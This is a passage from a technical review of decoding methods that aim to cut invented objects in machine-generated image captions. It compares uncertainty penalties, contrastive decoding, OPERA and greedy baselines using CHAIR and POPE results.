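| Aleatoric | 0.1 | 9.32 | 7,250 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Aleatoric | 0.4 | 9.32 | 7,051 | 5.1 | 0 |
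| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 9.33 | 6,800 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 9.43 | 4,349 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

The strongest epistemic penalty reduced the hallucination rate by about a third, from 5.5 to 3.6 percent, and cut object mentions by 11 percent. The strongest aleatoric penalty reduced the rate less, to 4.1 percent, but cut object mentions by 41 percent. With that penalty, more than a quarter of the captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

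The choice of which uncertainty to penalise matters most when the penalty is strong. Under strong penalties, captions with the epistemic penalty contained 6,912 object mentions at a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, while those with the aleatoric penalty contained 4,349 at 4.1 percent. The gap is much smaller with milder penalties. At a rate of 4.7 percent, the aleatoric penalty left 6,800 mentions, and interpolating between the epistemic results gives about 7,030, only 3 percent more.

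The captions lost objects without becoming much shorter. Under the strongest aleatoric penalty they became slightly longer, because the "no image" sentence has ten words and the average caption had 9.31. A researcher who checked only caption length would have missed the loss of content. Length was also a poor guide to object count in the human captions, which averaged 10.44 words but named only 6,114 objects from the MSCOCO categories, fewer than BUTD did without a penalty.

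### The price of removing an invented object

We can estimate how many correct mentions each penalty removed from Xiao and Wang's figures, though they did not calculate this themselves. Without a penalty, 5.5 percent of 7,328 mentions were invented, or about 403, leaving 6,925 correct. At an epistemic λ of 80, 3.6 percent of 6,493 were invented, or about 234, leaving 6,259 correct. The penalty therefore removed about 169 invented mentions and 666 correct ones. These are net figures, since a new caption can add objects as well as drop them.

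| Penalty | λ | Invented mentions removed | Correct mentions removed | Invented share of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 10 | 29 | 104 | 22% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 56 | 194 | 22% |
| Epistemic | 40 | 113 | 303 | 27% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 169 | 666 | 20% |
| Aleatoric | 0.1 | 12 | 66 | 15% |
| Aleatoric | 0.4 | 43 | 234 | 16% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 83 | 445 | 16% |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 225 | 2,754 | 7.5% |

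Deleting mentions at random would give 5.5 percent in the last column. The epistemic penalty was about four or five times as selective as chance, and the milder aleatoric penalties were about three times as selective. The strongest aleatoric penalty was barely better than chance. The published hallucination rates are rounded to one decimal place, so the number of invented mentions removed could be off by about seven in either direction. This makes the rows with the weakest penalties unreliable but hardly affects those with the strongest.

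Even the epistemic penalty removed more correct mentions than invented ones, and the ratio worsened as the penalty grew stronger. Up to a λ of 40, it removed 2.7 correct mentions for each invented one. Raising λ from 40 to 80 removed a further 362 correct and 57 invented mentions, or 6.4 correct for each invented. That increase benefits only readers for whom an invented mention does more than 6.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With the aleatoric penalty, raising λ from 1 to 4 removed about 16 correct mentions for each invented one.

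Generic captions probably account for most of the object mentions lost at the strongest aleatoric setting. If generic captions name no objects and the captions they replaced had an average number of mentions, they removed 28.4 percent of 7,328 mentions, or about 2,080 of the 2,979 lost. At the strongest epistemic setting, the same estimate gives about 340 of 835. The remaining losses came from captions that still described the picture.

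CHAIR does not penalise generic captions. "There is no image here" is false of a photograph, but it names no objects, so it lowers CHAIRs if it replaces a caption that named several real objects and one invented one.

### Why the aleatoric penalty favours stock sentences

Xiao and Wang suggest that penalising aleatoric uncertainty pushes the model towards low-entropy predictions in every context, regardless of the training data, while penalising epistemic uncertainty steers it towards contexts where its probabilities are reliable. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with how uncertainty accumulates over a caption.

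A true description adds aleatoric uncertainty wherever several next words would fit, such as "flowers", "white" or "tulips" after "a vase of". But when the model has memorised a sentence, such as one that begins "there is no image here to", it is almost certain of each remaining word, so the rest of the sentence adds almost nothing to the penalty.

These invented totals for two complete captions show what follows:

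| | Ordinary true caption | Memorised stock sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −8 | −20 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 12 | 3 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Score, aleatoric, λ = 1 | −20 | −23 |
| Score, aleatoric, λ = 4 | −56 | −32 |
| Score, epistemic, λ = 80 | −20 | −24 |

The stock sentence is far less probable than the true caption, but a strong aleatoric penalty outweighs that difference. The epistemic penalty doesn't, because all the models predict a similar range of words after "a vase of", which keeps epistemic uncertainty low. The penalty therefore lowers the true caption's score only slightly more than the stock sentence's. A still larger λ, or a picture for which the models' predictions differ more, could reverse the result, which would explain why 4.6 percent of captions were generic even with the epistemic penalty.

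The "no image" sentence comes from the people who wrote MSCOCO's captions. *ECCV Caption* (2022), which corrects errors in the dataset, lists 18 test captions in which the writers complain that they can't see a picture. Three are identical to the sentence that Xiao and Wang quote. Others include "I am unable to see an image above" and "Why is my first one a blank every time". The models presumably learned the sentence from similar complaints in the training captions.

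Machine translation has a well-studied parallel. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1 to 2.0 percent of their training examples the translation was mostly a copy of the original sentence. Their English-to-French model gave the first word of such a copy a very low probability, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. A copy that entered the beam therefore soon outscored the other candidates. Copies made up 2.6 percent of the output with a beam of one and 3.5 percent with a beam of 20.

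In translation, a wide beam was enough to produce the bad sentences. BUTD, by contrast, produced no generic captions under ordinary beam search, only as the uncertainty penalty grew. The mechanism is similar, though, because a rare sentence with very predictable words can score highest once the decoder favours predictability strongly enough.

### Two captions under a growing penalty

Xiao and Wang published two examples of the epistemic penalty at work.

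| λ | Image of a vase | Image of a cutting board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table | a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food |
| 20 | a vase filled with lots of white flowers | a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food |
| 80 | there is a vase that has flowers in it | a cutting board that has a bunch on it |

At a λ of 20, the caption for the first image no longer mentions a table, which the image does not contain, and it adds the correct colour of the flowers. This caption is therefore both more accurate and more detailed. At 80, the caption omits the colour again and begins with "there is", like the "no image" sentence.

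The second caption doesn't change at 20. At 80, it loses "wooden" and "food" and becomes hard to understand. None of this damage would appear in the object counts, because neither cutting boards nor food is among the 80 MSCOCO categories. The estimates of correct mentions removed therefore leave out some of the detail that the penalty removes.

A penalty of λ = 20 improved the caption for one of the two images and had no effect on the other, while λ = 80 made both captions worse than they were at 20. A single λ for all images will therefore be too strong for some and too weak for others.

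### Limits of the method

Xiao and Wang acknowledge that uncertainty depends more on the context than on the word the decoder picks, and say that its relationship with hallucination may be much more complicated than a linear one. They also accept that the penalty does not remove errors the model is very confident about.

Xiao and Wang point out that limiting a text's total uncertainty can also make it shorter and worse. Each added word can only increase the total, so the penalty favours captions that end sooner. The effect was small for BUTD, whose nine-word captions became about a fifth of a word shorter. The penalty would accumulate over far more steps in vision-language models, which write a hundred words or more, but Xiao and Wang tested only short captions.

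Computation is another obstacle to using ensembles of these larger models, because the decoder has to run every model at every step. Five models need about five times the computation of one. Five separately trained copies of the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 would have 35 billion parameters in total. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Trust*, describe such ensembles as "heavy" and use a single model instead.

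### Later methods

Research on decoding has since moved in other directions. In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort recent methods into contrastive, guided and parallel decoding, the last of which mainly saves time. But newer work on vision-language models still uses parts of the 2021 method.

*Beyond Single Models* (2025) also uses an ensemble, but it combines different vision-language models, such as InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, token by token. This avoids training several copies of one model, though the decoder still has to run them all. The paper's comparison with other decoders on CHAIR doesn't measure recall, so it doesn't show how much detail the combined model keeps.

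Fang and colleagues measured uncertainty in the image rather than the caption. A vision-language model receives an image as a series of *visual tokens*, each representing a small patch. Their method, Dropout Decoding, finds the distribution of words the model associates with each patch, then measures how far it is from the average over all patches. The method treats patches far from the average as having high epistemic uncertainty.

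The decoder then makes three versions of the image input, hiding patches at random in each. The most uncertain patches have a 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the version, and the least uncertain a 10 percent chance. The model predicts the next token from each version, and the decoder picks the majority prediction. If there is a tie, it uses the prediction from the version with the fewest hidden patches. An optional extra pass first finds the patches that support the model's initial choice of word and keeps them from being hidden, which roughly doubles the computation.

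The table compares the full method with greedy decoding and beam search. Precision and recall come from the THRONE benchmark.

| Model | Decoding | CHAIRi (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 12.8 | 77.2 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 13.9 | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dropout Decoding | 11.7 | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 7.9 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
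| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 6.9 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Dropout Decoding | 6.6 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Greedy | 8.1 | 83.0 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Beam search | 7.1 | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Dropout Decoding | 7.4 | 84.2 | 80.5 |

Dropout Decoding lowered CHAIRi by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points compared with greedy decoding, without lowering recall. This slightly improves the trade-off, but ordinary beam search had a lower CHAIRi on LLaVA-NeXT. The method also uses "epistemic" differently from Xiao and Wang, since it compares patches within one image rather than the predictions of several models. Fang and colleagues found that high values mark patches with a lot of information, such as one showing the word "Berlin". The method may therefore hide some of what a detailed caption needs, which is a good reason for the protective extra pass.

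*On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* (Seo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looks for uncertainty even earlier, in the image encoder. The method adds a small amount of noise to the image, chosen to disturb the encoder as much as possible, and marks as uncertain the patches whose internal representation changes most. The encoder then ignores those patches in its middle layers. Captions for images with more uncertainty had higher CHAIRi and CHAIRs and lower F1 scores. The noise test is about five times faster than *Monte Carlo dropout*, an older way to estimate epistemic uncertainty by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

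The closest successor in form is the beam search of Zohrabi and colleagues, which replaces uncertainty with a direct estimate of whether each named object is real. The estimate comes from HaloProbe, their hallucination detector, trained on labelled MSCOCO images. The decoder samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens, keeps the one with the lowest hallucination score, and repeats this until the description ends. The score is:

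hallucination score = (invented objects + confidence in those verdicts) − β × (real objects + confidence in those verdicts)

The confidence terms mainly break ties between continuations with the same counts. Zohrabi and colleagues set β to 0.1, so one object judged invented outweighs about ten judged real. Unlike the 2021 penalty, this score depends on which objects are named and rewards correct mentions. It can therefore rank "shelf" above "table" after the same words, and a caption that names nothing scores worse than one that names only real objects.

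| Model | CHAIRi, ordinary → guided beam search (%) | F1, ordinary → guided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.6 → 7.2 | 74.6 → 76.1 |
| Shikra | 13.6 → 5.8 | 74.5 → 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 10.5 → 4.1 | 69.2 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 → 4.9 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.5 → 5.2 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

CHAIRi fell by 38 to 61 percent, while F1 hardly changed. The captions still lost some detail. Judging by the figures for LLaVA-1.5, recall fell from 67 to just under 65 percent, while the share of invented mentions more than halved. The detector was trained on labels for the same dataset as the test images, so its advantage may be smaller on other kinds of picture.

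## What do contrastive decoding and attention penalties add to greedy decoding?

A new decoding method can lower the hallucination rate simply by replacing a worse decoder. Contrastive decoding, the most widely used family of decoding methods for vision-language models, at first looked successful mainly against random sampling, which usually invents more objects than greedy decoding. Most of its advantage disappears when it is compared with greedy decoding, and in some tests it makes captions worse. OPERA, a beam search that penalises certain attention patterns, does better against greedy decoding, but its developers did not measure how many real objects it leaves out of captions.

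### Sampling, greedy decoding and beam search

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, captioned 500 MSCOCO images with three vision-language models, using both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 1. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered CHAIRs from 57.4 to 50.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5, from 31.2 to 22.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 33.5 to 29.4 percent for InternVL3. CHAIRi also fell, by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points.

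Sampling does worse than greedy decoding because it occasionally picks an unlikely word. If the unsuitable words have a combined probability of 1 percent at each step, a 100-token caption has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Greedy decoding picks an unsuitable word only when the model ranks it first.

*Nucleus sampling* avoids much of this problem by drawing only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability such as 0.9. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found little difference between nucleus sampling and greedy decoding on two of four older models. On the other two, greedy decoding's CHAIRs score was 3.8 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2 points higher for InstructBLIP.

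Beam search also has mixed effects. In the 2018 tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, it reduced hallucination for every model with ordinary training, but not for every model trained on CIDEr. For LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions, Huang and colleagues found that a beam of five lowered CHAIRi from 14.7 to 13.9 percent but raised CHAIRs from 45.0 to 48.8 percent. This can happen when captions name more objects at a slightly lower error rate. When Huang and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, beam search lowered both measures.

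### Subtracting the scores for a noisy image

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the influence of the language prior, which can make a model name a refrigerator because kitchens usually have one. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version, **visual contrastive decoding** (VCD). At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the clear image and once from a copy covered in random noise. The decoder then combines the two sets of raw scores:

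adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the clear image − α × score with the noisy image

The setting α controls the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. An α of zero gives ordinary decoding.

The method assumes that adding noise to an image makes the model rely more on what is usual. For example, as Leng and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a black banana, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also invented more of the objects that are common in MSCOCO or that often appear together.

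The earlier example of a kitchen with a goat but no refrigerator shows the intended effect. Suppose the noise hides the whole picture, so the model gives each word a probability equal to how often that word follows "a kitchen with a stove and a" in ordinary captions. With an α of 1, the new probability of each word is proportional to its clear-image probability squared, divided by its noisy-image probability.

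| Next word | Clear image | Noisy image | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| goat | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| all other words | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The contrast corrects the error because adding noise to the image made "refrigerator" more likely and "goat" less likely. If the noise had lowered the score for "refrigerator" more than the score for "goat", the same formula would have favoured "refrigerator".

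The subtraction can also promote nonsense. A word with a probability of 0.001 for the clear image and 0.0000001 for the noisy one would end up with a higher score than the goat. VCD therefore applies a **plausibility cutoff**, which Leng and colleagues call an adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if

probability with the clear image ≥ β × probability of the likeliest token with the clear image

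The usual value of β is 0.1. In the example, the most likely word has a probability of 0.51, so the cutoff is 0.051, which keeps "goat" and removes the nonsense word. The cutoff uses only the ordinary prediction, so a decoder can apply it without contrastive decoding. When β is 1, only the most likely token remains, so the result is the same as greedy decoding.

The contrast can also make sampling more like greedy decoding. If the model gave every word the same score when shown the noisy image, the subtraction would lower each word's score by the same amount. With an α of 1, the result would be equivalent to doubling the original scores, as a temperature of 0.5 does. Likely words would become more likely, even though the prediction from the noisy image contained no information about which objects were invented.

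Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, describe three variants that create the second prediction differently:

- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image clear but adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, these were 100 of the 576 tokens.
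- Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) keeps only the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the others to zero.

### Reported gains and coverage

Leng and colleagues tested VCD mainly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in an image. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions. On one set of MSCOCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.4 points over sampling, from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 87.1 to 88.5 percent.

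They also varied the cutoff on MME, a benchmark of questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,279 on the perception questions with ordinary sampling and 1,299 with the contrast but no cutoff. The standard deviation between runs was almost 40 points, so this difference could easily be chance. The score rose to 1,341 with a β of 0.1 and to 1,474 with a β of 0.5. Leng and colleagues concluded that the cutoff plays a critical role, and their results suggest it accounts for most of VCD's gain on this benchmark.

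GPT-4V also rated the accuracy and detail of longer answers out of 10. Compared with sampling, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating from 3.23 to 4.15 and its detail rating from 3.54 to 3.85. Both ratings also rose for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. Leng and colleagues used only 24 images for this test and did not measure CHAIR or coverage.

Chen and colleagues later measured both on AMBER, using LLaVA-1.5. As a baseline, they sampled from the 50 most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.9.

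| Decoding | CHAIR (%) | Coverage (%) | Answers with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10.6 | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| VCD | 10.5 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| ICD | 8.9 | 51.5 | 40.2 |
| SID | 8.0 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| AvisC | 10.7 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

Compared with sampling, SID reduces hallucination and increases coverage, and ICD does the same to a smaller extent. VCD and AvisC slightly increase coverage and leave hallucination almost unchanged.

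The table has no row for greedy decoding, but Wang and Lai used it with LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER and got 7.7, 51.7 and 36.0 percent, in the same order. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and other settings may also differ between the studies. It suggests that greedy decoding achieves about the same balance as SID, the best of the four methods, without a second prediction at every step.

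### Penalising attention to summary tokens

Huang and colleagues developed OPERA, which changes beam search according to how the model distributes its attention. They noticed that models sometimes attend very heavily, for many steps, to a token with little meaning of its own, such as a full stop. They call these *summary tokens* and suggest that the model uses them to store a condensed version of the earlier text. As the model relies more on this summary, it may neglect the image and write what usually comes next, such as cars after a road.

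Invented content often began within ten tokens of a summary token. On 5,000 MSCOCO images, CHAIR scores were also higher for parts that came after more summary tokens. The CHAIR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those parts also come later, and models invent more objects late in a caption anyway.

The penalty works as follows:

1. The decoder looks at a window of recently generated tokens and records how much attention each one gives to the others before it. It leaves out the image and the prompt.
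2. It multiplies these attention weights by 50, so that strong ones are above 1 and weak ones are below 1.
3. For each token in the window, it multiplies together the scaled weights that the token has received at successive steps.
4. It subtracts the largest of these products, times a penalty weight, from the scores that beam search uses to choose the next token.

Suppose a full stop receives attention of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.08 at three successive steps. Multiplying each weight by 50 gives 3, 2.5 and 4, and the product of these is 30. For a word that receives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, the product is about 0.4. The full stop has the larger product, so the penalty would depend on it. Because the weights are multiplied together, the penalty is large only when attention stays high over several steps.

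The decoder may therefore not detect the pattern until the model has already named an invented object, so OPERA includes a *rollback*. If the same token has the largest product in at least 15 recent steps, the decoder returns to that token and chooses a different continuation. After five returns to the same place, it goes back one token further.

Huang and colleagues compared OPERA with ordinary decoders on 500 MSCOCO images, allowing up to 512 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIRs, then CHAIRi, in percent.

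| Model | Greedy | Nucleus sampling | Beam of five | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 / 23.7 | 54.6 / 24.8 | 55.6 / 15.8 | 46.4 / 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 9.9 | 32.6 / 10.7 | 30.6 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 / 14.7 | 48.8 / 14.2 | 48.8 / 13.9 | 44.6 / 12.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 / 15.4 | 55.6 / 15.4 | 50.4 / 13.3 | 36.2 / 12.1 |

OPERA had the lowest CHAIRs on every model, and no other decoder had a lower CHAIRi. The comparisons include greedy decoding and beam search with the same beam size, so a weak baseline does not explain the whole gain. But the gain varies a good deal between models. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's CHAIRs was only 0.4 points below greedy decoding's, well within the margin of error for 500 captions.

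On Shikra, OPERA lowered CHAIRs by 28 percent compared with beam search, but CHAIRi by only 9 percent. On MiniGPT-4, it lowered CHAIRs but did not change CHAIRi. One would expect CHAIRs to fall more than CHAIRi if the captions named fewer objects, and Huang and colleagues did notice slightly shorter output. They report that GPT-4V rated OPERA's answers as more correct than those from beam search and about as detailed, but they did not measure recall or coverage, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better trade-off.

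On LLaVA-1.5, the penalty alone lowered CHAIRs from 48.8 to 45.2 percent, and adding the rollback lowered it to 44.6. The rollback mattered more on Shikra, where CHAIRs fell from 50.4 to 41.8 percent with the penalty alone and to 36.2 with both.

Changing the penalty weight does not trade hallucination against detail the way changing λ does in Xiao and Wang's method. When Huang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 10 on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs stayed between 44.6 and 47.6 percent with no steady trend. The default weight of 1 gave the lowest CHAIRs, and the other four weights all gave a higher CHAIRs than greedy decoding. CHAIRi stayed between 12.8 and 13.5 percent, always below greedy decoding's 14.7.

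OPERA has little effect on answers of fewer than ten tokens, because the attention pattern has no time to develop. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't correct errors caused by poor vision, such as confusion between objects of similar shape or colour.

The same experiment tested DoLa, a contrastive method from text generation that compares predictions from late and early layers of one network. DoLa's CHAIRs was no lower than greedy decoding's on three of the four models. Later studies found similar results for the contrastive methods designed for images.

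### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) made the first detailed challenge in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They argued that VCD and SID improve POPE scores by making models answer "yes" more often. They used greedy decoding throughout this test.

| POPE questions | Decoding | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random absent objects | Greedy | 39.2 | 87.1 |
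| | VCD | 46.4 | 88.6 |
| | SID | 42.3 | 87.9 |
| GQA, misleading absent objects | Greedy | 54.0 | 80.9 |
| | VCD | 63.3 | 78.0 |
| | SID | 57.8 | 79.9 |

GQA is another set of images, and its misleading questions are about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. Extra "yes" answers improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions, where it had originally answered "yes" too rarely, but lowered its accuracy on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often.

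The corrupted input makes the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the resulting prediction shifts answers towards "yes". When Yin and colleagues used only VCD's noisy input, the share of "yes" answers on the MSCOCO questions fell to 28.2 percent.

One control reproduced the gain from contrastive decoding without any contrast, by changing the answer to "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. It reached 89.6 percent on the MSCOCO questions, a point higher than VCD. Better POPE scores are therefore poor evidence that a method will reduce the number of invented objects in captions. A decoder that answers "yes" more readily could even increase it.

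Bendre and colleagues found much the same in a test with 9,000 MSCOCO questions. Adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 percent. VCD and ICD both reached 85.0 percent, and SID reached 85.9. They chose the best of many constants they tried on the same questions, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the result shows that a method can raise the score without using the image to decide which answers to change.

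### The cutoff without the contrast

Yin and colleagues' second argument concerns tests that use sampling. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 has to say whether a picture shows a cell phone. It gives "no", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling would get this wrong about once in eleven tries. With a β of 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12 percent, just high enough to remove "yes", and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding.

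They also measured CHAIRs for captions.

| Decoding method | With greedy decoding (%) | With sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| Cutoff alone | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| VCD | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| SID | 24.9 | 25.2 |

Without a contrast, the cutoff can't change greedy output, so the first two figures in the greedy column must be the same. With sampling, the cutoff alone lowered CHAIRs by 0.8 points, which could be chance. VCD and SID raised CHAIRs under both decoders, and their NoCaps scores fell under greedy decoding. The contrast therefore showed no benefit on this test that the cutoff could explain.

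Bendre and colleagues extended the comparison to three models, including two newer ones. They used 500 MSCOCO images, the official implementations, an α of 1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIRs, then CHAIRi, in percent.

| Decoding | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 33.5 / 9.1 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 57.4 / 17.3 |
| VCD, β = 0.1 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 57.2 / 17.4 |
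| VCD, β = 0.2 | 33.1 / 9.1 | 25.1 / 8.1 | 56.2 / 16.5 |
| SID, β = 0.1 | 33.2 / 9.3 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 51.8 / 15.0 |
| SID, β = 0.2 | 33.0 / 9.2 | 27.8 / 8.6 | 51.5 / 14.8 |
| Cutoff alone, β = 0.1 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 53.4 / 16.3 |
| Greedy | 29.4 / 8.1 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 50.0 / 13.9 |

Greedy decoding did best on both measures for every model. The cutoff alone achieved about half of greedy decoding's CHAIRs improvement over sampling on LLaVA-1.5, and more than 90 percent of it on the other two models.

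With a β of 0.1, the contrastive methods differ from the cutoff alone only in the contrast, so comparing them shows what the contrast adds. The contrast raised CHAIRs by 3.5 to 6.1 points in five of the six cases. The exception was SID on LLaVA-1.5, where it lowered CHAIRs by 1.6 points, so a test on that model alone would have made SID look useful.

Yin and colleagues say that the cutoff makes sampling approximate greedy decoding, which is accurate for one-word answers but overstated for long ones. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers as the fraction of their distinct tokens that appear in both. On LLaVA-1.5, the average overlap with greedy answers was 0.34 for ordinary samples, 0.41 with a β of 0.1, and 0.97 with a β of 1. At its usual setting, the cutoff still allows quite varied text. It probably lowers CHAIR by removing the least likely words, which may be enough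 even when the caption differs from the greedy one.

### Random noise in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random adjustments to the scores of likely tokens. These adjustments had the same average and spread as the changes they had recorded from VCD and SID. They kept the cutoff and averaged the results over three runs on LLaVA-1.5.

| Adjustment | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
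|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2 | 17.4 |
| Random numbers matched to VCD | 51.4 | 14.1 |
| SID | 51.8 | 15.0 |
| Random numbers matched to SID | 51.5 | 15.0 |

The random numbers did much better than VCD and about as well as SID. They also beat the cutoff alone, which had a CHAIRs of 53.4 percent, by about two points. Because they contain no information about the image, this gap suggests roughly how much the scores can vary by chance. SID's small advantage over the cutoff could therefore be chance, but VCD's deficit is too large to explain that way.

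They also tested whether the contrast raised or lowered the scores of object words in the captions. For every model and method, it raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD raised the scores of 66.5 percent of invented objects and 61.1 percent of real ones.

This result overstates the problem, because a word is more likely to appear in a caption if the contrast has raised its score. Bendre and colleagues therefore also examined the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the decoder chose them. Among these candidates, the contrast lowered the scores of invented objects more often than it raised them in six of the nine combinations of model and method, though in three of those six the split was almost even.

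Raising an invented object's score does no harm if the scores of real objects rise more, so the difference between the average adjustments is more informative. These figures are the average adjustment for real objects minus the average for invented ones, among the ten candidates. A positive number means the adjustments favour real objects.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
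| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

VCD and ICD had almost the same effect on real and invented objects. SID favoured real objects on all three models, and its difference of 0.70 on LLaVA-1.5 would roughly double the odds of a real object against an invented one. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast carries no signal specific to hallucination, but that conclusion fits VCD and ICD better than SID. Some of SID's advantage may still come from making likely words likelier, since real objects already tend to have higher scores.

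The study has other limits. CHAIR covers only 80 object categories, the caption results leave out ICD, and the random-number test used only one model. Bendre and colleagues also did not measure recall, so they could not check whether greedy captions had fewer invented objects partly because they named fewer objects.

### A partial defence of the contrast

Chen and colleagues, none of whom developed VCD, ICD, SID or AvisC, defend some of the methods but agree that the cutoff and a preference for "yes" can distort benchmark results. Their benchmark, CONCOR, separates the contrast from these two effects. It uses 2,000 MSCOCO images, each with a question about which one of five objects is visible. The four absent objects include some that often appear in similar scenes and at least one that rarely does.

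The researchers read the model's scores before any cutoff and checked whether the contrast helped the real object more than the absent ones. They also measured accuracy by asking each question with its five options in five different orders, and counted it as correct if the model chose the right answer in at least three. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters.

| Decoding | Questions where the contrast favours the real object (%) | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
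|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD's contrast favoured the wrong objects on most questions, so strengthening it lowered accuracy further. ICD made small adjustments that were nearly always in the right direction. SID made larger, less reliable adjustments, which corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 correct ones wrong. AvisC and SID ranked above VCD and ICD across four models and two kinds of question. ICD was less dependable across these tests, and on the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP its contrast favoured the real object on only 5.6 percent of single-answer questions.

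This comparison is again with sampling. If the second prediction is nearly flat, the contrast raises the score of whichever object the model already prefers, usually the real one. Some of the success of ICD and AvisC could therefore come from sharper predictions. Greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much, but Chen and colleagues did not include it.

Success on these questions did not always carry over to captions either. AvisC was the best method on CONCOR, but its CHAIR score on AMBER was no better than that of sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest that the opening of a caption affects what follows. When they gave the ordinary decoder an opening written with AvisC, the hallucination rate in the rest of the caption rose from 21.3 to 23.3 percent. Openings from the other three methods raised it by about 1.2 points. The contrast may therefore improve an individual choice of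 object but affect the surrounding text in ways that cancel the benefit.

### Baselines for new decoding methods

VCD's contrast has no measurable benefit in the caption tests, where greedy decoding and sampling with the cutoff alone both give lower hallucination rates than VCD. SID and AvisC may favour real objects in individual choices, and ICD may do so on some models, but neither VCD nor SID has beaten greedy decoding on CHAIR in the direct comparisons. OPERA has beaten both greedy decoding and beam search, clearly on some models and barely on LLaVA-1.5, so its gains don't come only from moving towards greedy output.

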